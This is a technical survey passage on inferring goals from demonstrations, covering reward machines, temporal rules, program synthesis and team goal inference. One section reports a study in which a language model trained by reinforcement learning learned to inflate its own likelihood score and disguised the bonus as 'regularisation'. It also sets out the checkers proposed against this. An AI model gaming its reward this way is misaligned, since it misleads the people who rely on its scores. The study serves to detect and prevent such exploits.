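This needed very few demonstrations. In the key task, and in a harder one where the agent searches several rooms for the key, cutting the number from ten to one did not change how fast the agent learned. In a maze with blocked doors and hidden keys, six demonstrations worked about as well as ten, but performance fell sharply with fewer than six. Two neural methods that learned from demonstrations without a sketch scored close to zero in the key task.

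These numbers are weaker evidence about goal inference than they seem, because the engineer had already decided which events matter and how they depend on one another. The single demonstration only had to settle how much each event was worth. Demonstrations can influence whether coffee must come before mail if the engineer writes one hole for "mail after coffee" and another for "mail without coffee", but not if the engineer writes a single hole for "mail".

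Zhou and Li also filled the holes at random, subject to the constraints, which gives some idea of how much the sketch and the demonstrations each contributed. In a larger version of the key task, agents trained on the random programs still learned faster than agents that got a reward only at the goal, so much of the benefit came from the sketch. In a larger version of the room search, the random programs did worse than the goal-only reward, while the values learned from demonstrations gave the fastest training, so the demonstrations mattered there.

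In a newer approach, language models write the whole reward program. *GRACE* (2025) gives code-writing models expert demonstrations and uses evolutionary search to generate and refine the programs. Without a sketch, the engineer can no longer guarantee that the program includes the right events.

### Temporal rules from good examples only

To learn a formula, a system usually starts with a truth value for every event at every time step. It generates candidate formulas, discards those that a demonstration violates and ranks the rest. The ranking matters because every history satisfies the formula "true", so no demonstration can rule it out.

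A single negative example, such as a recording of "mail, then coffee" marked as a failure, would eliminate every row of the table except "coffee, then mail". But demonstrations normally show a task done properly, and Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) point out in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* that collecting failures from a robot can be difficult and dangerous.

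Without failures, a learner can favour formulas that few histories satisfy. If each event happens at most once, there are five possible histories: the four in the table and the one where nothing happens. "Coffee, then mail" allows one of them, "both, in any order" allows two, "mail only" allows three and "true" allows all five. If people choose evenly among the histories their goal allows, the demonstration has a probability of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/5 under these formulas, respectively. After four demonstrations in the same order, the probability under "both, in any order" is 1/16.

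That looks like strong evidence that the order matters, but only if we assume that people choose evenly. Someone who always gets coffee first out of habit, but would be happy with either order, would produce the same four recordings. A system that prefers precise formulas can also choose one that is too narrow, since the most precise formula allows only the exact path in the recording. Systems therefore need a penalty for length or a fixed set of templates.

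The number of candidate rules grows quickly with the number of errands, even if the rules specify only which errands must come before which others. Two errands allow 3 such rules (coffee first, mail first or no constraint), three allow 19, four allow 219, and six allow 130,023. Conditions such as "until" or "never" add more. According to Baert and colleagues, methods that learn from good examples alone either search this space slowly or use only a few templates. A template such as "A, then B" shortens the search but excludes most of the goals someone might have.

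A robot typically cannot plan with a formula until another program converts it into an automaton, and this conversion can also take a lot of computation. "Do these ten errands in any order" is a short formula, but its automaton needs 1,024 states, one for each possible set of completed errands.

### Building the automaton directly

Baert and colleagues build an automaton from the demonstrations without using a formula. They assume that frequent states, such as a block resting in its final position, are subgoals, and they use clustering to find them. They represent each subgoal as a symbol and each demonstration as a word, with the symbols in the order the person completed the subgoals.

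Each state of the automaton is the set of subgoals completed so far. Suppose ten people run the office errand, seven getting coffee first and three delivering mail first. The first recording creates a state for "nothing done", one for "coffee done" and one for "both done". When someone delivers the mail first, the algorithm adds a state for "mail done" and connects it to the existing state for "both done". It then counts how often people took each step, which gives probabilities of 0.7 for starting with coffee and 0.3 for starting with mail. To carry out the task, the robot takes the most probable step each time, but if the coffee machine is out of order, it can start with the mail.

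This is fast, and the automaton accepts every demonstration, but it can also accept orders nobody demonstrated. If one person does errands A, B, C, D and another does B, A, D, C, both pass through the state where A and B are done, so the automaton also allows A, B, D, C. That is a sensible guess unless the order of the earlier errands affects how the later ones should be done.

With a single recording of coffee followed by mail, the algorithm always returns "coffee, then mail", because it treats any order it has not seen as forbidden. Three other goals also fit the recording, but no probability in the result reflects this. The 0.7 and 0.3 in the larger example measure how often people chose each order, not how sure the learner should be.

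The method also has trouble with tasks that return to the same place, such as patrols, which need an automaton with loops. It records each subgoal at most once per demonstration and removes clusters that overlap with the starting position. If it were applied to the inspection robot's two rounds, it would drop area 1 and reduce the 17 visits to one each for areas 2, 3 and 4.

State merging can produce loops. It begins with a tree in which each demonstration is a branch, then repeatedly merges points from which the demonstrations seem to continue the same way. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) uses state merging for tasks such as an underwater mission in which a vehicle visits a shipwreck and a school of fish, in either order, and avoids coral.

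Merging has the opposite weakness from the method of Baert and colleagues, since a wrong merge can permit far too much. The demonstrations never touch the coral, but they also never touch most of the seabed, so good examples alone cannot show that coral is forbidden. Watanabe and colleagues have people state the safety rule, and the algorithm applies it throughout the merging. The learned automata never contained unsafe behaviour in their experiments, but the guarantee covers only the rules people state.

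### Recovering a reward machine from behaviour

Someone watching the office robot sees neither its rewards nor the state of its reward machine. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, prove that an observer can still recover the machine up to a certain point. They assume the observer knows each location's event label and the probability of each action the agent could take, for every location and every history of labels up to some length.

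The method relies on the observation that if the agent acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. In the first office, where the desk is in the middle, the robot at the desk goes left when it has no coffee and right when it has some, so "nothing yet" and "coffee" must be separate states.

The robot's behaviour after delivering the mail before the coffee is more informative. If the goal is "coffee, then mail", the early delivery changes nothing, and the robot still goes for coffee and then returns to the tray. If the goal is "both, in any order", the robot is equally likely to go left or right at first but mostly goes left after delivering the mail, so the early delivery must have its own state. This comparison distinguishes the two goals, which the single demonstration could not, but it requires an early delivery,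 which a competent demonstrator with the first goal would rarely make.

The algorithm collects every pair of histories that must lead to different states and gives them to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The algorithm tries machines with one state, then two, and so on until it finds a machine that fits. A separate IRL step adds the rewards.

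The result is unique only up to policy equivalence. Shehab and colleagues call two machines policy-equivalent in a given environment if agents that optimise for them act the same way everywhere, after every history, so no number of demonstrations in that environment can distinguish them. Histories of length $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ are always enough to identify a machine up to policy equivalence, where $|S|$ is the number of locations and $u_{\max}$ is the largest number of machine states allowed.

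One test was a patrol through four rooms on a grid with 16 cells. The formula gives a history length of $16 \times 4^2 = 256$, but histories of length 6 were enough in practice. The solver found six machines, all identical to the true one except for how their states were numbered. It satisfied 7,264 conditions in less than a second.

In another, more worrying test, an agent had to stack blocks in one arrangement and then a second, without passing through a forbidden arrangement on the way. If it succeeded, it got a reward of 1 forever. If it passed through the forbidden arrangement, it got 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. After either ending, nothing the agent does can change its reward, so it acts at random and the two endings look the same to an observer. More than 1,000 machines with up to four states fitted the behaviour, and so did a smaller machine with three. Searching for the smallest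 machine can therefore lose a distinction that the designer cared about.

The proofs also assume that the observer knows the exact action probabilities after a large number of histories, which would take more data than any demonstrator provides. A handful of recordings gives only rough estimates of a few of these probabilities. Shehab and colleagues leave the effect of using such estimates to later work.

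A second paper by Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), removes the assumption that the observer knows the labels. The solver must therefore infer both the machine and which locations count as the same event. The required length of history stays the same, and an extended version requests more data only where it would help. The examples are small grid worlds.

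Robots with cameras need a less exact method. In *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) clustered video frames and used each cluster as a state of the reward machine. One demonstration was enough for stacking three blocks in a fixed order, but placing three blocks in any order took six, because there are six ways to go from one placed block to two and each demonstration shows one of them. By the same count, four blocks would need at least 12 demonstrations and five would need at least 30.

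### Do people's goals fit into programs?

Researchers came up with the tasks described so far, and they tend to choose tasks that suit their language. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, asked people to invent goals. Their participants explored a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and made up single-player games with a scoring system. The final collection has 98 games, such as putting a bin on the bed and throwing balls into it.

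The researchers translated each game by hand into a language based on PDDL, a standard notation for planning problems. Every program has one part that describes how to play and another that computes the score. It can also contain setup instructions for the room and a condition for ending the game. An interpreter turns the program into a state machine, runs it on a recording of someone playing and returns the score.

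People reused a small number of building blocks. When the researchers ignored which objects were involved, the five most common structures made up 47.5% of all uses. But half of the 126 structures occurred only once. A language without these rare structures would miss only about 12% of uses, but it couldn't express the games that contain them.

Davidson and colleagues also built a generator of new games. They described each program by 89 features, such as its size and whether its parts refer to one another, and trained a scoring function to rate the human games above randomly damaged copies. An evolutionary search then repeatedly altered programs, sorted them into niches by their main features, and kept a new program if its niche was empty or it scored higher than the program already there. Of the 2,000 resulting games, 94% scored higher than the lowest-scoring human game, which is expected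 because the search selected games by score.

Human ratings are a better test. In the study's preprint (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024), 100 people gave 892 sets of ratings on seven 5-point scales without knowing where the games came from. Generated games that shared a niche with a human game showed no statistically significant difference from human games on any scale. Generated games from niches without a human example scored about 1.4 points lower than human games for being human-like and about 1 point lower for being understandable and fun to play.

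The published abstract calls the first group "indistinguishable" from human games, which slightly overstates the evidence. The human games scored 0.2 points higher on human-likeness, with a standard error of 0.27, so the data are compatible with a real difference of half a point. Agreement among raters was also rather poor, which makes differences harder to detect.

For goal inference, the more relevant result is that so many invented goals could be written as programs, although the researchers left out six games as unclear or underspecified and two as too complex. They accept that translating by hand involves arbitrary choices, and that some goals, such as "I want to do well in school", may not fit this form.

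Participants in the study described their games in words, so it did not infer goals from behaviour. Davidson and colleagues suggest using such programs as the prior in Bayesian goal inference, in place of a short list of candidates. Their follow-up, *Goal inference using reward-producing programs in a novel physics environment* (2025), studies inference with objectives that people created in a physics game. A prior learned from human games could help with the office errand, because it would give little weight to the many goals that fit the recording but that nobody would have.

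### What the words in a goal refer to

People often give readability as a reason for writing goals as programs or automata. Anyone can read $\mathbf{F}(\text{coffee} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\text{mail})$ after a minute of explanation, but they can't tell from the formula whether its two events are detected correctly. Suppose the detector for "coffee" responds whenever the robot is within 2 metres of the machine, and the corridor to the mail tray passes 1 metre from it. Every trip to the tray then counts as fetching coffee first. The learner infers "coffee, then mail" from recordings of people who only delivered mail, and a robot can satisfy the formula without carrying anything.

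The systems in this section all depend on such detectors but obtain them in different ways. Zhou and Li assume that an expert supplies a function that recognises events like unlocking a door. In the automata of Baert and colleagues, a subgoal is a centre point and a radius, so too large a radius merges two places and too small a radius misses a sloppy demonstration. Their camera system gives each state a typical image from the recording. A person can look at this image but cannot tell from it which details matter. Davidson and colleagues left a few rare predicates out of their interpreter, and preferred missing an event that happened to counting one that did not.

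Learning the events from raw data means nobody has to define them, but it makes the result harder to read. In their 2026 paper, Shehab and colleagues recover labels that are just numbers attached to sets of grid cells. A machine that requires "label 2, then label 5" may produce exactly the right behaviour, but someone still has to look at the cells to learn that label 2 means coffee.

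## Searching for the program that best explains the demonstration

Once designers have fixed a language and its event detectors, the system must choose one program from all those the language allows. A list of everything the person did, in order, always fits the demonstration, but it is a bad program. A robot that replays the list to fetch coffee will fail if someone moves the coffee machine. The search therefore needs a fast way to go through the candidates and a basis for choosing among those that fit. Early systems mostly favored simpler programs.

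### Handing the search to a solver

*PLANS* (Dang-Nhu, 2020) works from videos of an agent following the same unknown program from different starting positions. The agent is either Karel, a robot on a small grid with walls and markers, or a player in ViZDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom.

The system, also called PLANS, first uses a neural network to convert each video into the sequence of actions the agent took and facts about each moment, such as whether the way ahead was clear. A solver then looks for a program that turns the facts into the actions. It starts from a program template with holes and translates the problem into logical constraints whose solutions are programs that fit every example. If filling the holes can produce such a program, the solver will find it. The programming language was small enough that each query took only a few seconds.

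To favour simple programs, PLANS first allows the solver no "if" or "while" statements, then one, then two, and stops at the first program that fits. Suppose a video shows a Karel robot moving forward twice, reaching a wall and turning. Given only this video, the search stops at the list "move, move, turn", which fits without any "if" or "while". Now add a second video in which the robot starts one square closer to the wall and moves only once before turning. No plain list fits both videos, so the search continues until it finds "while the way ahead is clear, move; then turn".

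A solver treats every example as correct, which is a serious problem when a neural network supplies the examples. In ViZDoom, one monster can block the view of another, and for more than 99% of the test programs the network misread at least one action or fact in the 25 videos. One misreading can be enough to rule out the correct program. Dang-Nhu's system, PLANS, therefore filters the videos by the network's confidence, judging each video by its least certain prediction. It first discards videos in which the confidence for any action falls below a fixed threshold, then drops those with the least certain facts until the solver finds a program that fits the rest.

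Without filtering, the ViZDoom programs behaved correctly from new starting positions 26% of the time. Filtering with fixed thresholds raised this to 78%, about the same as the best earlier neural system, and the adaptive version reached 88%. Filtering is risky because a network's confidence is often lowest in rare situations, which may provide the only evidence for a branch. If only one video shows the agent retreating from two monsters and PLANS drops it, the final program will contain no retreat. This evidently did not happen often with 25 videos per program.

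In Karel, where the network's readings were reliable, the synthesized programs behaved correctly 92% of the time but matched the original program's text only 34% of the time. Dang-Nhu attributes the gap to programs that are worded differently but behave the same, such as "if clear, move, else turn" and "if not clear, turn, else move". This probably explains most of the gap, although two programs can also agree on every test position and behave differently elsewhere.

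### Loops and conditions from a single recording

Patton, Rahmani and colleagues (2023), in *Programming-by-Demonstration for Long-Horizon Robot Tasks*, wanted programs for household chores, which often need loops inside loops. Their running example is a hotel worker who shows a robot how to collect dirty sheets. The bed in the first room has one dirty sheet and one clean one. The worker opens the laundry bin, puts the dirty sheet in and closes the bin. In the second room both sheets are dirty and both go in. The recording has 12 actions, and the intended program is roughly this:

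```
for each room:
    go to the room and open its bin
    for each bed in the room:
        for each sheet in the room:
            if the sheet is dirty and lies on this bed:
                put the sheet in the bin
    close the bin
```

Neither a bed nor dirt appears in any of the 12 actions, so the system, PROLEX, has to find both in a symbolic description of the rooms, which lists each object's properties and its relations to other objects.

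PROLEX first replaces each object with its type, so "grab sheet 1" and "grab sheet 3" both become "grab sheet". This turns the recording into a string of 12 symbols. An off-the-shelf learner then finds short regular expressions that match the string. In these patterns, a star follows a part that can repeat, and a question mark follows a part that can be missing. PROLEX translates each star into a loop and each question mark into an "if". It also adds commands to look for objects, since the robot must perceive a bin before it can open one. The result is a sketch of the program with holes for the types of object to loop over and the conditions to test.

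The largest test environment has 80 types of object, so two such holes can be filled in 6,400 ways. PROLEX tries the most probable fillings first. To find them, it describes the sketch in English, blanks out a hole and uses BERT, a small language model, to rate the possible words. In the worked example, BERT gives "bed" a probability of 0.8 and "chair" 0.1. Once "bed" is in place, it gives "dirty" 0.75 and "folded" 0.2.

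PROLEX also checks whether a partly filled sketch can still match the recording. With a sketch that lacks the "if", the robot would grab every sheet the program loops over. Each room has two sheets, so the robot would grab at least four, but the worker grabbed only three. Filling the remaining holes cannot change that, so PROLEX drops the sketch and all its completions. Patton and colleagues prove that this check never discards a partial program that could still match the recording.

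The tests of PROLEX covered 40 chores in three environments, the largest with 1,109 objects. Within two minutes, PROLEX found a program that fitted the demonstrations in 80% of the 120 cases. In 81% of the solved cases, or about 65% of all cases, it found the intended program from one demonstration. CVC5, a general-purpose synthesis tool, solved 25% even when it started from the correct sketch. A GPT-based synthesiser solved none, but that comparison is from 2023 and is a poor guide to what current models can do.

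"Dirty" is not the only property that could fit the recording. Any property that the three collected sheets share and the fourth lacks would also fit. If the dirty sheets were also white and the clean one blue, "white" would fit equally well. BERT rates "dirty" almost 40 times higher than "white", which is probably right in a hotel. But if the hotel were replacing its white sheets with blue ones, the robot would learn the wrong task from a correct demonstration. The worker would get no warning, because PROLEX returns the first program that fits.

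Patton and colleagues also make no allowance for mistakes in the demonstration. They count a program as consistent only if it produces exactly the recorded actions when run in the original scene. If a worker picks up the clean sheet by mistake and puts it back, the intended program cannot reproduce the recording.

### What counts as simple

PLANS and PROLEX both prefer simple programs, but they would rank the programs for the hotel example differently. PLANS counts branches, so a list of 12 actions, which has none, is simpler than any program with a condition. PROLEX looks for short patterns, so replacing repeated actions with a loop makes the program simpler. PROLEX's measure is better suited to learning from one recording, because under PLANS's measure no program is simpler than the list.

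In Bayesian inference a preference for simplicity becomes part of the prior. A common version is

$$p(E) \propto 2^{-L(E)}$$

where $L(E)$ is the number of bits needed to write down program $E$. Each extra bit halves the prior probability. A condition that takes 5 bits to write must make the demonstrations at least $2^5 = 32$ times more probable to be worth including. This is one form of the minimum description length principle, which looks for the program that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data.

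A program's length depends on the language it is written in. "Dirty" is short if the language has a word for it and long if the program must define it from pixel colours, so choosing the vocabulary also sets part of the prior. Other systems use a cruder penalty. In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, Memery and Subr (2026) evolve programs that detect events such as bounces in physics simulations, and subtract points for long code and slow running.

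Searching for the simplest goal that fits the demonstration gives the wrong answer for the cabinet walk. A person who passes the cabinet and leaves by the door has satisfied both "reach the door" and "cabinet, then door". The first goal is shorter, so the search would always return it, however often the person took the detour. To use the detour as evidence, the search has to account for how a sensible person with each goal would have behaved.

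### How RIR scores a program

Zandonati and colleagues built this comparison into the search. Their method, Rational Inverse Reasoning (RIR), looks for the Python program under which the demonstrator's behaviour makes the most sense. The planning task that each program returns has only three building blocks: reach a certain condition, complete several tasks in order, and maintain a constraint during a task. For one of their examples, putting utensils in a pot upright and in order of size, a program could look like this:

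```
explain(scene):
    utensils = all utensils in the scene, sorted by size
    return (keep each one upright while doing this):
        put the first in the pot, then the second, and so on
```

In a scene with a spatula and a brush, the function returns "spatula in the pot, then brush in the pot, both upright". With other utensils, it returns a different task that serves the same purpose.

The search runs in rounds:

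1. RIR reconstructs each demonstration in 3D and lists which relations hold between objects at each moment, for example that the mug is on the coaster.
2. A vision-language model receives the demonstrations, the reconstructed scenes and a description of the available commands, and proposes a pool of programs.
3. RIR runs each program on the starting scene to get a task, then checks whether the demonstration completes that task. A program that fails the check gets a score of minus infinity.
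4. For each remaining task, the planner generates several strategies, including ones the demonstrator did not use, and samples many ways to carry out each of them.
5. RIR uses these samples to estimate how probable the demonstration is under the program. It adds up the logarithms of these estimates over all demonstrations, with an optional simplicity prior, and rescales the results into weights.
6. The vision-language model receives the scored programs with notes on their problems, such as a subgoal that the demonstration never reached. It revises the weak programs and adds new ones, while RIR keeps the best from earlier rounds.

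After the last round, RIR returns the program with the highest score. The third step penalizes programs that merely copy a recording. For example, a program that puts the mug at fixed coordinates may pass in one scene, but it fails when a second demonstration has the coaster somewhere else.

The fourth step takes most of the computing. RIR needs enough workable motions to estimate how hard the task is, whereas an ordinary planner can stop after finding one. RIR runs the samples in parallel on graphics processors and reuses them when two programs produce the same task.

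### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

RIR applies the Boltzmann model twice. A strategy is an ordered list of steps, such as "pick up the mug, put it on the coaster". Carrying it out involves particular grasps, positions and paths, which together make up a motion. The two probabilities are

$$p(\text{strategy}) \propto e^{-\beta_{\text{plan}} F} \qquad\text{and}\qquad p(\text{motion} \mid \text{strategy}) \propto q(\text{motion})\, e^{-\beta_{\text{traj}} C}$$

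where $C$ is the cost of the motion and $q$ is how often the planner would propose it. Motions that break the rules of the task get a probability of zero. The two rationality parameters are separate because people can be careful about one thing and sloppy about the other. Someone may choose the best order for a job and still move the mug in a wobbly line.

$F$ is the cost of the strategy as a whole. The obvious choice would be the cost of its cheapest motion, but Zandonati and colleagues use a quantity called free energy:

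$$F = -\frac{1}{\beta_{\text{traj}}} \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{-\beta_{\text{traj}} C_j}\, v_j\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of sampled motions, and $v_j$ is 1 if motion $j$ works and 0 if it fails. A strategy has low free energy if it takes little effort and most of its sampled motions work.

The difference matters when something is in the way. For example, a demonstrator moves a bottle aside and then puts a mug on a coaster, and the observer wants to know whether moving the bottle was part of the task. If both rationality parameters are 1, moving the bottle first always works and has a cost of 3, so its free energy is 3. Putting the mug down directly has a cost of 1.

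If the bottle is well clear of the coaster, the direct strategy always works and has a free energy of 1. Someone who only wanted the mug on the coaster would then move the bottle with probability $1/(1+e^{2}) \approx 0.12$, so moving it is good evidence that the bottle mattered. If the bottle is right in front of the coaster, perhaps one direct attempt in 100 gets past it. The free energy of the direct strategy rises to $1 + \ln 100 \approx 5.6$ and the probability of moving the bottle to 0.93, so moving it is hardly evidence that the bottle mattered. An observer who considered only the lowest-cost direct motion would calculate a cost of 1 in both cases, and would conclude each time that the person wanted the bottle moved.

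All of this depends on the planner generating the direct strategy. A task can have infinitely many strategies, and RIR compares only a limited set. If the direct strategy is missing, moving the bottle is the only option in the set and gets a probability of 1, even when the bottle was nowhere near the coaster.

### How strict was the goal?

A demonstrator puts a mug on a coaster, keeping it upright the whole way. The goal could be "mug on the coaster" or the stricter "mug on the coaster, upright throughout". Both goals fit the demonstration, and the strategy is the same for both.

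Suppose only 2% of the efficient ways to put the mug on the coaster keep it upright. This figure is illustrative, since the real share depends on the mug, the robot arm and the scene. The looser goal spreads probability over all of these motions, while the stricter goal restricts it to the upright ones, making each of them $1/0.02 = 50$ times as probable. One upright demonstration therefore favours the stricter goal by a factor of 50.

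RIR would not account for this without a correction. A planner given the stricter task proposes upright motions from the start and finds plenty of them, so the stricter task looks as easy as the looser one. The denominators of the two probabilities are then about equal, and the factor of 50 disappears.

The specificity correction gives the stricter goal a bonus, computed from the motions that the planner sampled for the looser goal. RIR measures what share of those motions, weighted by cost, also satisfies the stricter goal, and adds the negative logarithm of that share to the stricter goal's score. For a share of 0.02, the bonus is $-\ln 0.02 \approx 3.9$.

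Goals with several requirements need several steps. Zandonati and colleagues go from "put the mug down" to "put it on the coaster" and then to "keep it upright". If 10% of the motions that put the mug down leave it on the coaster, and 2% of those keep it upright, only about 2 in 1,000 motions sampled for the weakest goal would meet both requirements, which is too few for a good estimate. If 1,000 motions are sampled at each level instead, about 100 pass the first comparison and 20 pass the second.

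The weakness is that these motions come from the planner rather than a person. If people who only want a mug on a coaster keep it upright 95% of the time out of habit, the correct factor is about 1.05 instead of 50. RIR also treats demonstrations as independent given the goal, so a second upright demonstration raises its factor from 50 to 2,500.

The mistake is harmless with a mug, but it matters more when the rare feature is an accident, such as passing within 3 centimetres of the sugar bowl. Few sampled motions would do that, so "stay close to the sugar bowl" would get a large bonus. If no sampled motion did it, the share would be zero and the formula would give an infinite bonus, so an implementation needs a safeguard for that case.

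A simplicity prior counteracts this. If the words for "upright" take 5 bits, one demonstration favours the stricter goal by a factor of only $50/32 \approx 1.6$, and two favour it by a factor of about 78. RIR makes this prior optional and relies mainly on the vision-language model to propose goals a person might plausibly have. That is reasonable for the sugar bowl, which a good model would not include in a proposed goal. It helps less when an accident looks deliberate, such as when a demonstrator happens to pick up the red blocks first.

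### What the method takes for granted

RIR is limited by what its planner can do. In the current version, the planner can only pick objects up, move them and place them. Someone could in principle add pushing or pouring, but RIR does not learn new movements itself. If a demonstrator waters a plant, the planner cannot generate pouring as a strategy, so it cannot judge how sensible the pouring was. RIR's judgments also depend on its cost function. If the cost function leaves out the risk of a spill, putting a mug down directly may seem more rational than pulling the coaster closer first.

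Zandonati and colleagues acknowledge that the proposals are not samples from a true Bayesian posterior. They describe the loop as repeated scoring of a finite pool, so a program can get a high weight even if the right program is missing from the pool. Each program also has its own weight, so three versions of the same goal would together get three times the weight of one. This has little effect on the final answer, since RIR keeps only the best program, but it would matter to anyone who used the weights to measure uncertainty.

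Even so, combining the vision-language model with the planner seems to work better than using either alone would. The model proposes ideas that no solver could enumerate, and the planner rejects those that only sound good. On a real robot arm, RIR found the intended program for three of four tasks from one demonstration.

### Programs that exploit the score

A search that rewards high scores can also find programs that score well for the wrong reason. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly this can happen when a language model trains on the score. Its programs are probabilistic, meaning each one describes how some data could have arisen by chance and reports how probable the data are under that description.

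The data were three coin flips. A language model with 4 billion parameters wrote programs to explain them, and reinforcement learning rewarded it with the logarithm of the probability that each program reported. A valid program for a fair coin gives each of the eight possible sequences a probability of 1/8. But the programming language, PyMC, has a command that adds any number to this logarithm. A program that uses it to add 7 reports a "probability" of $e^7/8 \approx 137$ for any sequence.

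No probability can exceed 1, which leads to a clean test. Karwowski and colleagues require the reported values for all possible data to add up to 1:

$$\sum_{y} Z(y) = 1$$

For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum. Any failure of this condition is called likelihood hacking. The program without the bonus meets the condition, while the one with the bonus has a total of about 1,097 instead of 1. Other ways to violate it include counting the same observation twice and adding two probability densities without averaging them.

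The exploits appeared by the fifth training step in both runs. Some programs labelled the bonus as something legitimate, such as "regularisation". The command that adds to the score appeared in 4.6% of working programs in one run and 3.6% in the other, whereas untrained models produced exploits of any kind less than 1% of the time. The instructions had listed that command among the permitted ones, which made it easier to find. Blatant cases stayed rare in these short runs of fewer than 30 steps. In each run, fewer than 70 of about 17,000 working programs reported a probability above 1.

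The proposed remedy is to restrict the language so that programs that fail the test cannot be written. In the safe version, a program must use each data point exactly once by comparing it with a proper probability distribution. It may not add arbitrary numbers to its score or add densities together. Karwowski and colleagues prove that every program in this language passes the test, because the total probability splits into one factor per data point, and each factor sums to 1 over the values the point could have taken.

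They also wrote checkers for two real languages. The one for PyMC rejected all 20 exploits in a test set and accepted one honest program, but a single case is too few to show how often it would reject good work. It also can't guarantee that it will catch every exploit, because Python programs can change their own components while running. The checker for Stan, a stricter language, offers a stronger guarantee but restricts what people can write. Of 1,163 Stan models that Karwowski and colleagues collected online, 62% fitted the restrictions with no changes or only mechanical ones.

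RIR is less exposed to this. Its programs only describe a task and the planner computes the score, so a program cannot add a bonus to its own score. The vision-language model also does not train on the scores, but it receives them between rounds, along with a note when a requirement adds little specificity. This feedback encourages it to add requirements that the planner's samples rarely meet, such as matching accidental features of the recording.

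New data would expose only one of these problems. A requirement to pass the sugar bowl would probably fail on the next demonstration, as long as the search had not used that demonstration to write the program. But a program that adds 7 to its score does so on new coin flips too, so only inspecting the program itself will reveal the problem.

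## Inferring the goals of several agents from few labels

The searches described so far explained what one demonstrator was doing. In a team, every member has a goal that the observer can't see, and the members have to guess one another's goals too. Sangwon Seo and Vaibhav Unhelkar built a small example called Movers for *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations*. Alice and her robot teammate Rob must carry three heavy boxes to a flag. Each box takes both of them to lift, so if Alice goes to the top box and Rob to the bottom one, neither box moves.

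An observer who assumes that the team shares one goal will misread this behaviour. Suppose each agent steps towards their own target 90% of the time and towards the other box 10% of the time, and Alice takes three steps up while Rob takes three steps down. If both want the top box, these six steps have a probability of $0.9^3 \times 0.1^3 \approx 0.0007$. The probability is the same if both want the bottom box, so the observer stays undecided however long the two keep walking this way. If Alice wants the top box and Rob the bottom one, the probability is $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$, which is 729 times higher. Methods that infer rewards by assuming an equilibrium have a related problem, since Alice could do better by walking to Rob's box.

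She will probably notice this and change her mind, so the observer also has to decide when her goal has changed. Suppose Alice keeps her goal from one step to the next with a probability of 95% and otherwise switches. She takes three steps up and then one down. These four steps have a probability of 0.063 with a slip on the way to the top box and 0.030 with a change of goal. If the next step is also down, the probabilities are 0.006 with two slips and 0.025 with a change of goal. A change of goal therefore becomes the more likely explanation only after the second step down.

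### How the combinations multiply

With four possible goals each, two agents have $4^2 = 16$ joint assignments of goals and five agents have $4^5 = 1{,}024$. Because goals change, the observer has to consider every move from one assignment to another at each time step, which squares these numbers. Inferring each agent's goals separately is much cheaper:

| Agents | Joint assignments | Joint changes per time step | Changes per time step if inferred separately |
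|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 256 | 32 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 80 |

Inferring each agent's goals separately is valid as long as the agents influence one another only through things the recording contains. In Seo and Unhelkar's model, Alice's next goal depends on her current goal, on where everything is and on what she and Rob have just done, but not directly on Rob's goal. Once the observer has recorded the positions and actions, learning Rob's goal would therefore reveal nothing more about Alice's. But if the two had agreed on a box over a radio that nobody recorded, separate inference would miss the resulting link between their goals.

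Seo and Unhelkar's 2022 algorithm, the Bayesian Team Imitation Learner (BTIL), uses the joint calculation during training, although their assumptions would have allowed the one that takes less computation. They use that one later to infer goals from new recordings.

### Filling in the missing labels

BTIL learns how each team member acts when they have a given goal and how their goals change. It starts with a guess at every missing goal label and then repeats two steps. First, it counts how often each action goes with each goal in each situation, and uses the counts to estimate how each team member behaves. Second, it goes through each unlabelled recording forwards and backwards, using these estimates to recalculate how probable each goal was at each moment.

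Uncertain labels enter the counts as fractions. Suppose the labelled recordings show Alice going up from a certain square three times while she wanted the top box. In an unlabelled recording, she also goes up from that square, and BTIL currently gives the top box a probability of 0.7. The count for "top box, go up" then rises to 3.7, and the remaining 0.3 is added to the counts for the other goals. As the labels improve, the fractions move closer to 0 or 1.

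Seo and Unhelkar first tested BTIL on recordings of two artificial agents. They labelled 20 of the 200 training demonstrations and left the other 180 unlabelled. In Movers, the teammates had different goals in 49% of the training data, so the test included plenty of poor teamwork. The main results depended on whether BTIL already knew the rules by which goals change:

| Training data in Movers | Alice's steps with the wrong goal, rules known | Alice's steps with the wrong goal, rules learned |
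|---|---|---|
| 20 labelled demonstrations | 30% | 31% |
| 20 labelled and 180 unlabelled | 15% | 30% |

The unlabelled recordings halved the error when the rules were known but hardly reduced it when BTIL had to learn them. In both cases, though, they helped BTIL estimate how the agents act. In a second task, Cleanup, each agent can carry a bag alone, and the two only have to avoid going for the same one. In this task the unlabelled recordings reduced the error for Alice from 54% to 42%, even though BTIL had to learn the rules.

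Knowing the rules for when goals change greatly reduced errors. A baseline that assumed completely random movement got 72% of Alice's steps wrong without the rules and 29% with them. That 29% error rate was slightly better than BTIL's with the same rules and 20 labelled demonstrations.

In the second test, 33 people each worked with a robot avatar on a screen. This produced 66 recordings of Movers and 99 of Cleanup, two thirds of which were used for training. To learn people's goals, the researchers interrupted them every five steps, or whenever a box or bag changed state, and asked them to select their destination.

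| Share of training recordings with labels | Wrong goal in Movers | Wrong goal in Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14% | 30% |
| 50% | 16% | 35% |
| 20% | 20% | 42% |
| Random baseline | 72% | 77% |

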